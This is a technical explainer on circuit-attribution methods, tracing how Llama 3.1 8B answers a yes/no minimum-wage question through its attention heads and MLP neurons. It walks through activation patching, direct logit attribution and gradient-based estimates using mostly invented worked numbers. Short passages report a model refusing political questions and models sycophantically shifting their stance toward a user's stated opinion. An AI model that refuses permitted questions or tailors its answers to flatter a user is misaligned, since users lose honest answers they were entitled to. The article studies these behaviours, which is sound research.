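# Tracing How a Language Model Answers a Policy Question Through Its Attention Heads and MLP Neurons

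## How a policy answer becomes a number that can be explained

Circuit attribution is a set of methods for working out which internal parts of a language model contributed to a particular output, and by how much. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes as the effort to understand how neural networks reach their decisions. Researchers developed most of these methods on grammar and factual recall tasks. A smaller body of work applies them to policy questions such as "Should the government raise the minimum wage? Answer Yes or No."

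That is a policy question in the ordinary sense of what a government or public body should do, not the machine learning sense of an agent's rule for choosing actions. The instruction to answer in one word turns a political answer into a comparison between two words, and the model already computes a number for each of them.

### From the question to two logits

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. The model is small enough for researchers to study its individual components, and several of the studies on circuits use it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. That makes 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in total.

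The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 128,000. For each token position it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, which at the start represents that one token and nothing else. Every layer then adds to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself; components take their input from it and add their output back. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

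r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its MLP, short for "multi-layer perceptron".

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from them, and adds a projection of the result to the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, as Elhage and colleagues show, so credit can be assigned to each head separately. Heads matter a good deal for the minimum-wage question because the model produces its answer at the last position, which starts out with only the end of the prompt. Information about "raise" or "wage" can reach that position only through attention.

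MLP neurons work within a single position. In Llama they are gated, a design from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. If x is the (normalised) residual stream, a neuron's activation is

h = Swish(x·w) × (x·v), with Swish(z) = z × σ(z)

where w and v are vectors fixed after training and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The neuron then adds h times a third fixed vector, u, to the stream. Since x·v can be positive or negative, so can h. One and the same neuron can therefore push towards Yes on one prompt and towards No on another.

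After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and compares it with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is about 128,000 raw scores, called logits, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. For the running example only two of them count:

logit difference = logit(Yes) − logit(No) = ln[P(Yes) / P(No)]

A difference of 0 means that the two words are equally likely. At +2.4, Yes is about eleven times as likely as No.

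Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of Yes, which is easier to grasp, because the logit difference matches the way the model adds up its components' contributions. A component that adds 1 to the difference does so whatever the other components contribute, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. In their example, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of measure can change which components look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

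The logit difference can rise because the Yes logit went up or because the No logit went down, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two separately. It also yields a number when the model is about to produce neither word, and then it compares two unlikely words. This is a practical concern with political prompts because models sometimes refuse to answer them. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put contentious political questions to ten models. When the prompt included a short biography of the user, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time on the first attempt.

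A one-word answer also doesn't fully represent what a model would write at length. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected both five-point multiple-choice answers and free text from seven open-weight models. The two formats were on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases. An explanation of the one-word answer therefore covers only that answer, and explaining full arguments requires other methods.

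### Three contrast pairs

Suppose Llama returns +2.4 for the minimum-wage question. (This figure and those derived from it are invented for illustration.) Many properties of the prompt could have contributed: it is in English, is about wages, proposes a rise, and lists Yes before No. To separate their effects, researchers compare two prompts that differ in only one of these properties.

| Contrast pair | One prompt | The other prompt | What differs |
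| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Should the government **raise** the minimum wage? Answer Yes or No. | Should the government **lower** the minimum wage? Answer Yes or No. | The proposal |
| Deference | The question alone | **I support a higher minimum wage.** Then the same question | The user's stated view |
| Answer format | The same question, with "Answer **A for Yes or B for No**" | The same question, with "Answer **A for No or B for Yes**" | The labels of the options |

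The content pair comes closest to what most people mean by the model's position. Its wording needs care, because replacing a political term with a synonym can change the model's answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and kept the underlying question the same. In multiple-choice format, the seven open-weight models switched sides in 24.0% of the pairs. Averaged over multiple-choice and free text, they switched in 16.9%, compared with 4.2% for three closed models. Some switching is reasonable, since the paired terms have different connotations, as the researchers acknowledge. But if a content pair changed both the proposal and the political slant of its wording, a difference in the answers could come from either.

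A model defers when it agrees with a view because the user holds it. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured deference in 13 models using 450 policy dilemmas. A panel of three language models, two of which were also among the 13, rated each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Llama-3.3-70B's responses were 10.3 points further right when the user voiced a right-leaning opinion than when the user voiced a left-leaning one, and Qwen3-32B's were 1.1 points further right. Kimi-K2.5's were 5.2 points further left, which means it moved away from the user's opinion.

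Fu and colleagues also tried an identity label, such as "Committed Conservatives", with no opinion attached. Models whose answers shifted a lot with the label tended to shift little with the opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models). With so few models the exact ranking is uncertain, but the result is enough to show that "I support a higher minimum wage" and "I am a progressive" need separate contrast pairs. Adding a sentence to only one prompt makes it longer, so the two prompts no longer line up token by token. Comparing "I support" with "I oppose" keeps the lengths equal and varies only the direction of the view.

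The answer-format pair guards against the possibility that the model favours a word or letter regardless of what it stands for. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models classification questions about legal texts. On the English tasks, the 8B Llama 3.1 chose the second option 479 times out of 3,394 when the options had neutral names. When Braun rephrased the choice so that the second option became "No", the count rose to 1,391. Braun then asked whether the model *disagreed*, so that "No" meant the first option. If the model had kept to the choices it made under neutral names, it would have answered "No" about 2,900 times, but it did so 1,390 times.

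Braun concludes that models lean towards "No" in English regardless of what it means, but the counts for this particular model fit at least as well with an answer that barely depends on what "No" stands for. Either way, part of a Yes-minus-No score can come from the words themselves. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards Yes and others strongly towards No. The order of the options can also matter. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were small for most of the models, but under a yes/no format gpt-5-mini shifted by up to 23.3 percentage points towards the option that came last.

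Swapping the labels makes it possible to estimate the model's stance and its letter preference separately. Suppose the logit of A minus the logit of B is +1.5 when A means Yes, and −0.9 when A means No. If stance and letter preference add, then stance + preference = 1.5 and −stance + preference = −0.9, so the stance toward Yes is 1.2 and the preference for the letter A is 0.3. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses this kind of balanced design on real survey items, including a question on affirmative action in which "Favor" and "Oppose" are assigned to A and B in both orders.

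Label swaps matter in circuit analysis because some components may process only the labels. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes earlier research that isolated "correct letter heads", attention heads that promote an answer letter based on its position in the list of letters. Such a head could score highly on the minimum-wage question even though it has nothing to do with wages.

### A question without an answer key

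In the grammar test that Arora and colleagues use, the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They subtract the wrong verb's logit from the right verb's, so a positive score always means that the model favors the right verb, and a part of the model that raises the score helps it do so.

The minimum wage question has no answer key, so the sign of Yes minus No shows only which answer the model favors. In the grammar test, every example points the same way, so the scores add up when researchers average them. Across policy questions, a model will lean Yes on some and No on others, so a plain average can be close to zero even when every individual answer is firm. Researchers therefore have to choose an orientation before averaging, for instance by counting movement towards the model's original answer as positive. The explanation then covers why the model gave that answer, not whether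 the answer was good.

The field's standard terms also fit policy questions less well. Much of the literature distinguishes a "clean" prompt, on which the model behaves correctly, from a "corrupted" one, on which it does not. Here the goal is to explain the difference between the model's answers to the "raise" and "lower" prompts, and neither prompt is a corrupted version of the other.

### Replacing one component at a time

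An attribution score quantifies how much a component contributed to the measured output under a stated method. One of the most direct methods is activation patching. For the content pair, a researcher runs the model on the "lower" prompt and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on the "raise" prompt, replaces the output of one attention head with the saved value from the "lower" run, and records the logit difference. The researcher repeats this second run for each of the other heads.

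Suppose "raise" has a score of +2.4 and "lower" has a score of −1.6, a gap of 4.0. If overwriting one head reduces the score for "raise" to +1.4 and leaves the score for "lower" unchanged, that head accounts for 1.0 of the gap, or a quarter of it. Doing this for every neuron would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so many studies estimate the effects with gradients instead.

A patching score reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses those that respond to a political leader in both. Patching between the raise/lower pair will likewise miss components that respond to "minimum wage" as a topic, however much they contribute to the answer.

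The direction of the patch also matters, because the two directions can identify different components. Copying activations from "lower" into "raise" shows which ones the original answer depends on, while copying from "raise" into "lower" shows which ones are enough to restore it. If two heads both carry the word "raise" to the final position and either is sufficient, overwriting one changes nothing, so each scores zero even though the answer depends on the pair. Real models have partial versions of this redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which other components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution, so the measured effect was less than a third of the true one.

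Ablation needs only one prompt. It removes a component's information by setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a set of texts (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. The choice of texts determines what mean ablation removes. Averaging over other yes/no policy questions preserves what they share, including the instruction to answer Yes or No, and removes what is specific to the minimum wage, whereas averaging over general text removes far more.

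### Testing a proposed circuit

A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of a behaviour. Arora and colleagues build theirs by ranking components by attribution score and keeping the top ones. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two components, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 9.2 million candidates for a twenty-token prompt, counting only neurons.

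High individual scores do not guarantee that the selected components work together, so the circuit needs a test as a whole. Arora and colleagues follow earlier work in using two measures. Write m(M) for the logit difference of the full model, m(∅) for its value when every candidate component is ablated, m(C) for its value when everything *except* the circuit is ablated, and m(C̄) for its value when *only* the circuit is ablated. Then

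faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

With several prompts, we average each difference over the prompts before dividing. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

Here is a set of invented results for the minimum-wage question:

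| Run | Yes minus No |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, m(M) | +2.4 |
| All candidates ablated, m(∅) | +0.4 |
| Only the circuit left intact, m(C) | +2.0 |
| Only the circuit ablated, m(C̄) | +0.9 |

Faithfulness is (2.0 − 0.4) / (2.4 − 0.4) = 0.8, and completeness is (0.9 − 0.4) / (2.4 − 0.4) = 0.25. The circuit reproduces most of the answer, but a quarter remains when the circuit is removed, so other parts of the model also push the answer toward Yes.

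Subtracting m(∅) matters because the ablated model is rarely neutral. Here it still leans toward Yes by 0.4, perhaps from a general preference for the word, and that lean should not count toward a circuit's faithfulness. But the subtraction also makes faithfulness unstable when the full model's score is close to the ablated model's. If the full model had scored only +0.5, the denominator would be 0.1, and a change of 0.05 in one measurement would move faithfulness by 0.5. Policy questions on which a model is nearly undecided are therefore the hardest to test this way.

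The scores also depend on the ablation procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) remeasured a well-known circuit for a task in which a model must name the right person. Faithfulness was lower when the experimenters replaced the ablated components' activations with activations from other prompts than when they used averages. It rose as they averaged over more prompts, and it changed when they ablated connections instead of whole components. A faithfulness score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers ablated the rest of the model.

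### What is encoded, what has an effect, and what reasoning took place

Studies of political answers tend to conflate three questions that require different evidence: what information the model's activations contain, which of that information affects the answer, and what reasoning, if any, led to the answer.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property, such as the political leaning of a text, from the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, so the information they find may play no part in producing the output.

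*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) gives a clear example of the gap between information and effect. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, a probe could recover which option the model would pick. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the probe at that point could still recover the position of the chosen content but not its letter, which could be recovered only later, close to the answer. They interpret this as two stages, in which the model first selects an option and then attaches a label to it.

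They next patched the directions in the residual stream that the probe relied on. This had a large effect on the answer at the last token before it. It had almost no effect just after the options, even though the signal was easy to decode there. The patch covered only the probe's own directions, so the model may carry the choice in other directions at that earlier stage. Even so, good decoding alone would have suggested the wrong place to intervene.

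It is harder to establish how a model reasons than which components affect its answer. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a high score does not show what a component represents. The most persuasive evidence comes from questions with a known intermediate step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", as we would expect if the model identifies the state before naming its capital.

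The minimum-wage question has no such checkpoint, because nobody can specify in advance a step that the model must take between the question and the answer. A model could reach Yes, with the same +2.4, by weighing higher pay against lost jobs or because its training text tends to pair the phrase "raise the minimum wage" with approval.

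## Contributions read directly from one run of the model

Because every head and neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, the final Yes-minus-No score is very nearly a sum of separate contributions. Direct logit attribution calculates how much each vector added to the score. It requires only one run on one prompt and no changes inside the model.

Direct logit attribution goes back to the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens, a technique that compares the residual stream with the vocabulary partway through the run. The logit lens gives the total contribution to the answer after each layer, and direct logit attribution splits that total into the contributions of individual components.

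### Splitting the logit difference

Let x be the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Written out component by component,

x = e + Σ a + Σ h u

where e is the embedding of the prompt's last token, the first sum runs over all heads (a is one head's output), and the second runs over all neurons (h is a neuron's activation and u its output vector). Some models also add fixed bias terms.

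In Llama, the final rescaling divides x by its root-mean-square size, ρ, and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain, γ. If U(Yes) and U(No) are the vocabulary vectors of the two answers, we can collect everything that happens after the last layer into one vector:

d = γ × [U(Yes) − U(No)] / ρ

with the multiplication done entry by entry. The logit difference is then the inner product of d and x, and it splits into

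logit difference = d·e + Σ d·a + Σ h (d·u)

A head therefore contributes d·a. A neuron contributes its activation times the projection of its output vector onto d.

Gao and Gao (2026) prove the same identity in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, treating each MLP layer as a single term. They studied small models that learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences "foo" or "bar". On every prompt, they added up the terms and compared the total with the model's actual score. The average error, in the same units as the logit difference, was 0.045 in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

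ρ is difficult to handle because it depends on x, and so on every component at once. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) deals with this in the usual way, by holding the scale at its value from the run. This is harmless if we only want to account for that run, but it matters if we use a contribution to predict what would happen without the component. Suppose a head contributes +0.3 to a total of +1.5. Without the head, the other terms add up to +1.2, but if x also becomes 4% smaller, the model divides by a smaller number and the result is 1.2 / 0.96 = +1.25. This calculation leaves out how later components would react to the change.

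The choice of d also determines which effects the method can detect. A component that raises the logits of Yes and No by the same amount gets a score of zero. Some components may respond to "Answer Yes or No" this way, making both words likely without favouring either. Direct attribution on the logit difference would miss these components, even though they could be essential to getting a one-word answer at all.

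### The minimum-wage question in numbers

Suppose a slightly reworded version of the minimum-wage question gives a logit difference of +1.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Source | Contribution to Yes minus No |
| --- | --- |
| Embeddings and biases | +0.1 |
| All attention heads | +0.6 |
| All MLP neurons | +0.8 |
| Total | +1.5 |

It is tempting to conclude that attention heads account for 40% of the answer. But +0.6 and +0.8 are net figures, and a lot of cancellation can sit behind them. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much across eighteen models. At the median, the contributions that pushed against the predicted token added up to seven times the net. At that ratio, our +1.5 would be what remains of +12.0 in favour of Yes and −10.5 against it. (Oskin compared one token with the average of the vocabulary, so the ratio for Yes against No could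 be quite different.)

Because of this cancellation, the number of components that matter depends heavily on how one counts them. For Llama-3.2 3B, Oskin ranked the components from the most positive contribution down and needed a median of 162 to reach 90% of the net contribution. Reaching 90% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values took 122,212 components. The first count is small partly because the ranking puts the largest positive contributions first and the negative ones, which lower the sum, last.

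Oskin argues that the contributions that cancel are mostly the model's internal housekeeping and not part of the answer. Removal experiments partly support this. In Llama-3.2 3B, removing the 16 top-ranked components was enough to change a typical prediction. In the twelve models that other groups trained, removing components at random changed fewer than 5% of predictions until more than a hundred were removed. So the answer does depend on the top-ranked components, but it may depend on others too.

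Attention's share of a circuit also depends on what counts as one component, so a statement such as "most of the circuit is neurons" means little unless it specifies the unit. An attention head passes on dozens of separate numbers, called channels, and Oskin counts each as a component. When Oskin instead counted whole heads in a small twelve-layer model, attention's share of the components behind a prediction rose from 27% to 45%.

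### Strong firing and large contributions

Take one neuron from the example. Its activation is −0.8 and the projection of its output vector onto d is −0.5, so it contributes

(−0.8) × (−0.5) = +0.4

which is half of the MLPs' net contribution. The neuron's output vector points towards No, but because the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts that vector and moves the answer towards Yes. Now compare a neuron with an activation of +6.0 and a projection of +0.01. It fires more than seven times as strongly and contributes only +0.06.

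Negative activations like this one are common in gated neurons such as Llama's. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) trace the strong ones to a large gate input, x·w, combined with a negative x·v. For example, if x·w = 2, the Swish function gives about 1.76, and multiplying that by x·v = −0.45 gives an activation of about −0.8.

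Oskin found that 48% of the components carrying a prediction in Llama-3.2 1B had negative activations, as did 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0% in GPT-2, an older model whose neurons have no gate. Oskin used each component's output vector to predict which tokens it would promote, then amplified the component to test the prediction. When Oskin ignored the activation's sign, predictions for the negative-firing components in Llama-3.2 1B were right 4% of the time. When Oskin took the sign into account, predictions across all of the model's components were right 96% of the time. Labeling a neuron a "No neuron" because its output vector resembles the word No risks the same error.

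Raw activation levels are still useful evidence about what a neuron responds to. If a neuron fires on wages in thousands of texts and on little else, it probably detects something about wages. But it could fire strongly on the minimum-wage question while writing a vector at right angles to d, and so add nothing directly to either side of the answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), accordingly treats ranking by magnitude as a separate method for selecting candidates for further inspection.

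Oskin also compared the two rankings on the small twelve-layer model by removing the top components from each and dividing the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. A high ratio meant a targeted effect. Removing strongly activated components tends to disturb the whole output distribution, which lowers the ratio. With 64 components removed, the ratio was 5.5 for the ranking by contribution and 2.7 for the ranking by activation. With four removed, the gap was narrower, at 3.6 against 2.9.

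### Where a head looks and what it writes

The contribution of a head splits further, by the token it takes information from. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write it as a sum over the tokens t of the prompt. In the notation used here,

d·a = Σ α(t) × s(t)

where α(t) is the head's attention weight on token t and s(t) is the projection onto d of what the head extracts from that position. An attention map shows only α. Here is an invented head on the minimum-wage question:

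| Position | Attention weight, α | Projection of what the head extracts, s | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "wage" | 0.70 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "raise" | 0.20 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| First token | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.3 |

An attention map would show the head attending to "wage" by far the most, but "wage" contributes nothing to the head's effect on the choice between Yes and No. Nearly all of that effect comes from "raise", which gets a fifth of the attention.

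Trained models show the same mismatch. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), small transformers classify elliptic curves from a list of values, one for each prime number. The primes that mattered most to the result (31, 13 and 19) were not the ones that received the most attention. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a model trained on Sudoku has heads that attend to digits already placed in certain columns. Direct attribution shows that such a head lowers the logits of those digits in that column, as the rules of the game require, although the attention map alone might suggest that it copies them into its answer.

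A head can also attend to a token simply because its attention weights must add up to 1. When a head has nothing to retrieve, its attention still has to go somewhere, and in many heads it goes to the first token of the prompt. Gao and Gao describe heads that find the right label among the examples. On prompts in which no label had yet appeared twice, one of these heads put 91% of its attention on the first token, and the heads as a group favoured no label. But when Gao and Gao erased what the heads took from the first token, the model's score for the correct answer fell by 0.33 on those prompts, so the token does contribute something.

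Splitting by token seems especially useful for the deference pair from the previous section. One could add up a head's contributions from "I support a higher minimum wage" and from the question itself, and see which total is larger. Zeng and colleagues did this for conflicts between an operator's instruction and a user's, and selected the heads in which the user's text contributed more. They then amplified the contributions to those heads from the operator's text and weakened those from the user's. On one set of prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the operator from 6.8% to 83.5%, so the split had evidently identified something the model's behaviour depends on.

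By the later layers, however, a position in the prompt holds information about more than its own word. In Gao and Gao's experiments, heads in the middle layers had already copied the topic or mood of each example sentence into the position of the label that followed it. Similarly, if the user's opinion comes before the question, information about it may have reached the position of "wage" before the head reads from that position, and the sum would count that information as part of the question's contribution.

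### From a head to a neuron

Much of what heads write is input for neurons in later layers and has little to do with the vocabulary yet. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) proposed scoring this link by the inner product of the head's output and the neuron's input weights. If the two vectors point the same way, the head raises the neuron's input.

They began with neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large whose output vectors closely matched a single word, such as "as" or "number". For each neuron they ran 10,000 prompts and kept the 20 that activated it most. On each, they scored every head in the same or an earlier layer, and called a head "active" if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean. Some heads were active in only some contexts. One helped activate the "as" neuron after phrases like "available as early" but not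 after "other kinds of work, such".

GPT-4 then wrote a description of when each head was active and used it to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, where guessing gives 0.5, so the descriptions captured something, but not much for most heads. Switching off a head lowered the probability of its word more on prompts where the head was active. This effect was small but statistically clear. It may have been small because other heads have the same function or compensate when one is switched off.

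The two-standard-deviation rule is a convenient cutoff and doesn't test whether a head is important. If the scores of 1,024 heads followed a normal distribution, about 23 would pass the threshold on any prompt, whether or not they mattered. The rule also selects only high scores, so a head that strongly suppresses the neuron never counts as active.

The score needs more care for Llama because each gated neuron has two input vectors, w and v, where a GPT-2 neuron has one. A head has an inner product with each vector, and neither alone determines the head's effect on the activation. If x·w is strongly negative, the gate is almost closed, and a head can change x·v a lot with little effect on the activation. If x·v is negative, a head that opens the gate makes the activation more negative. A head's effect on a neuron therefore depends on what all the other components have already written to the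 residual stream.

### The same component on two prompts

A neuron that contributes +0.4 towards Yes may be responding to the proposal, or it may push towards Yes on every question. Decomposing the answers to both prompts of the content pair helps distinguish the two cases. In the earlier example, the terms for "raise" add up to +2.4 and those for "lower" to −1.6, so the differences between matching terms add up to the gap of 4.0. A neuron that contributes +0.4 on both prompts accounts for none of this gap, while one that contributes +0.4 on "raise" and −0.3 on "lower" accounts for 0.7 of the 4.0.

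Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, made this kind of comparison for plus and minus signs in mathematical solutions. They averaged each MLP layer's direct contribution separately over cases where the model wrote a plus and cases where it wrote a minus. Layer 75 of Qwen-2.5-72B, which they call a "stamp", pushed towards minus in both. In determinant problems where the model correctly wrote a plus, the layer pushed against it by 1.02 on average. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B, an "amplifier", pushed towards whichever sign the model was about to write, by 3.38 on average in the corresponding plus cases.

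A component that simply favors the word "Yes" would show the kind of word preference that the answer-format pair is designed to detect. A component that only amplifies an answer is harder to identify, because it passes the comparison between "raise" and "lower" with a large score even if earlier components have already determined the answer.

### Effects that pass through later components

The main limit of this method is that it counts only direct effects. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines a component's direct effect as its isolated contribution to the output, and its indirect effect as the effect it has by changing how later layers behave. Suppose a head in layer 12 carries "raise" to the last position, and a neuron in layer 28 uses that information to add +0.4 towards Yes. Direct attribution gives the neuron +0.4 and the head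 roughly zero, even though the neuron could not have made its contribution without the head.

Gao and Gao's labelling task shows how large the difference can be. When they changed the examples so that the other label became correct, the score in Qwen3-4B moved by 1.33. Heads in the last six layers wrote 1.12 of that directly, while the heads that look up the label wrote 0.36. The final MLPs contributed in the opposite direction. Direct accounting, they write, credits each unit of the score "to the last component that wrote it". In a related experiment, they copied the outputs of twenty of the look-up heads from one prompt into another, which produced 60% of the full change in the answer.

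*How Alignment Routes* (2026) found the same thing on politically sensitive prompts, where a head with under 1% of the direct attribution was still causally necessary for the model's response.

Direct attribution favours late layers, as expected. In Oskin's twelve-layer model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components of the later half changed 32% of predictions, hardly more than the 29% for the earlier half. Some of the other models Oskin tested did not show this bias. Oskin also traced the inputs of the top-ranked components to the earlier components that supplied them, then repeated the process for those components. In Llama-3.2 3B this expanded the list from about 160 components to 3,726, or 1.2% of the model. The main reason to use gradients is that they can estimate indirect effects for every component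 at once.

Direct attribution can also err in the other direction, by crediting a component for output that later components erase. In a four-layer model, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*) found that six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. On a sentence about an object in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its score stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so it can't have been responding to the sentence. Their study covers one head in one very small model. They recommend averaging over varied prompts and checking the scores with activation patching, which measures direct and indirect effects together.

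## Contributions estimated with gradients

Activation patching captures indirect effects, but it needs a separate run for every component. At 0.02 seconds per run, patching all 9.2 million neuron activations of a twenty-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B would take about two days. Patching one component at a time would also miss interactions between components, and testing every combination of just 20 components would take more than a million runs.

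Gradients provide estimates of all these effects at once. The gradient of the Yes-minus-No score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train these models, calculates this rate for every activation in a single backward pass from the output to the input.

### Attribution patching

Write M(a) for the logit difference as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt held constant. If replacing the activation with its value from the "lower" prompt changes it by δ, then

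patching effect = M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ × M′(a)

The approximation replaces the true curve with its tangent line at a. For an attention head, whose output is a vector, the product becomes an inner product. This method is called attribution patching, and Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) credit it to Neel Nanda in *RelP*. It takes one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients, regardless of the number of components.

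Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "raise" and 0.5 on "lower", and the gradient on "raise" is +0.3. The estimated effect of patching is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.3 = −0.45, so the neuron contributes about 0.45 to the gap between the two answers. These numbers are invented, as are the others for the minimum-wage question below.

Attribution patching replaces the fixed direction d used in direct logit attribution with a gradient that also includes the response of every later head and neuron. The layer-12 head from the earlier example, whose direct attribution was roughly zero, therefore gets credit for its effect through the layer-28 neuron.

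The method can be inaccurate because the slope can change between the original activation and the patched one. Suppose the logit difference depends on an activation as M(a) = ln(1 + a), and patching moves the activation from 0 to 1. The slope is 1/(1 + a), which is 1 at the starting point, so the estimated effect is 1. The true effect is ln 2, or about 0.693. If we patch in the opposite direction, from 1 to 0, the starting slope is 0.5, so the estimate is −0.5, while the true effect is −0.693. The estimated effect is therefore twice as large in one direction as in the other, although the true effect is the same size in both.

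### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the way. For an activation that moves from a₀ to a₁,

score = (a₁ − a₀) × (average of M′ between a₀ and a₁)

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals M(a₁) − M(a₀) exactly. In the logarithm example, the slope falls from 1 to 0.5, and its average is 0.693. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, each of which needs its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points, with the last at the end of the path, which would give 0.669 in this example.

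The original method attributes an output to a network's inputs, and it can be extended to internal components in more than one way. One way is to move the input gradually from one prompt's to the other's and let the internal activations change with it. In their main experiments, Arora and colleagues instead move the internal activation itself, as if it were an input. They point out that such variants do not necessarily keep the guarantees of the original. The variants also differ a lot in how much computation they need. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a separate path for each attention head, which is accurate but takes ten backward passes per head and prompt. They estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

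One of the original guarantees is conservation: the scores add up to the output or, with a baseline other than zero, to the change in the output. Suppose a toy model multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, to give 6. If both inputs move together from zero, integrated gradients assigns 3 to each, for a total of 6. But setting either input to zero removes the whole 6. The scores divide the credit fairly but don't predict the effect of patching. No set of scores could do both here, because scores that matched the effect of patching each input would add up to 12.

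### Relevance patching

Like attribution patching, relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, but it changes the rules for that pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that passes an output's score backwards through a network layer by layer. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

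The model first runs normally on the prompt. RelP then treats each nonlinear step as linear, using fixed values from that run:

| Step in Llama | What RelP holds fixed | What can still vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling of the residual stream | The stream's root-mean-square size | The entries of the stream |
| Swish function, z × σ(z) | The factor σ(z) | z |
| Attention | The weight on each token | What the head extracts from each token |
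| Product of a neuron's two inputs | Nothing | Both inputs, with half the gradient each |

A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient that comes out of this modified backward pass. With a contrast pair, the difference between its activations on the two prompts takes the place of the activation. Arora and colleagues subtract the second prompt's activation from the first's, so a positive score means that the neuron supports the original answer. (A patching effect has the opposite sign, since overwriting such a neuron lowers the score.)

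The Swish function shows why holding a factor fixed can help. At z = −3, its value is −0.14 and its slope is −0.09, so multiplying the input by the slope gives +0.26, which has the wrong sign. If we hold σ(−3) = 0.047 fixed, we get −3 × 0.047 = −0.14, the actual value. RelP uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the function's current point, while an ordinary gradient uses the slope of the tangent.

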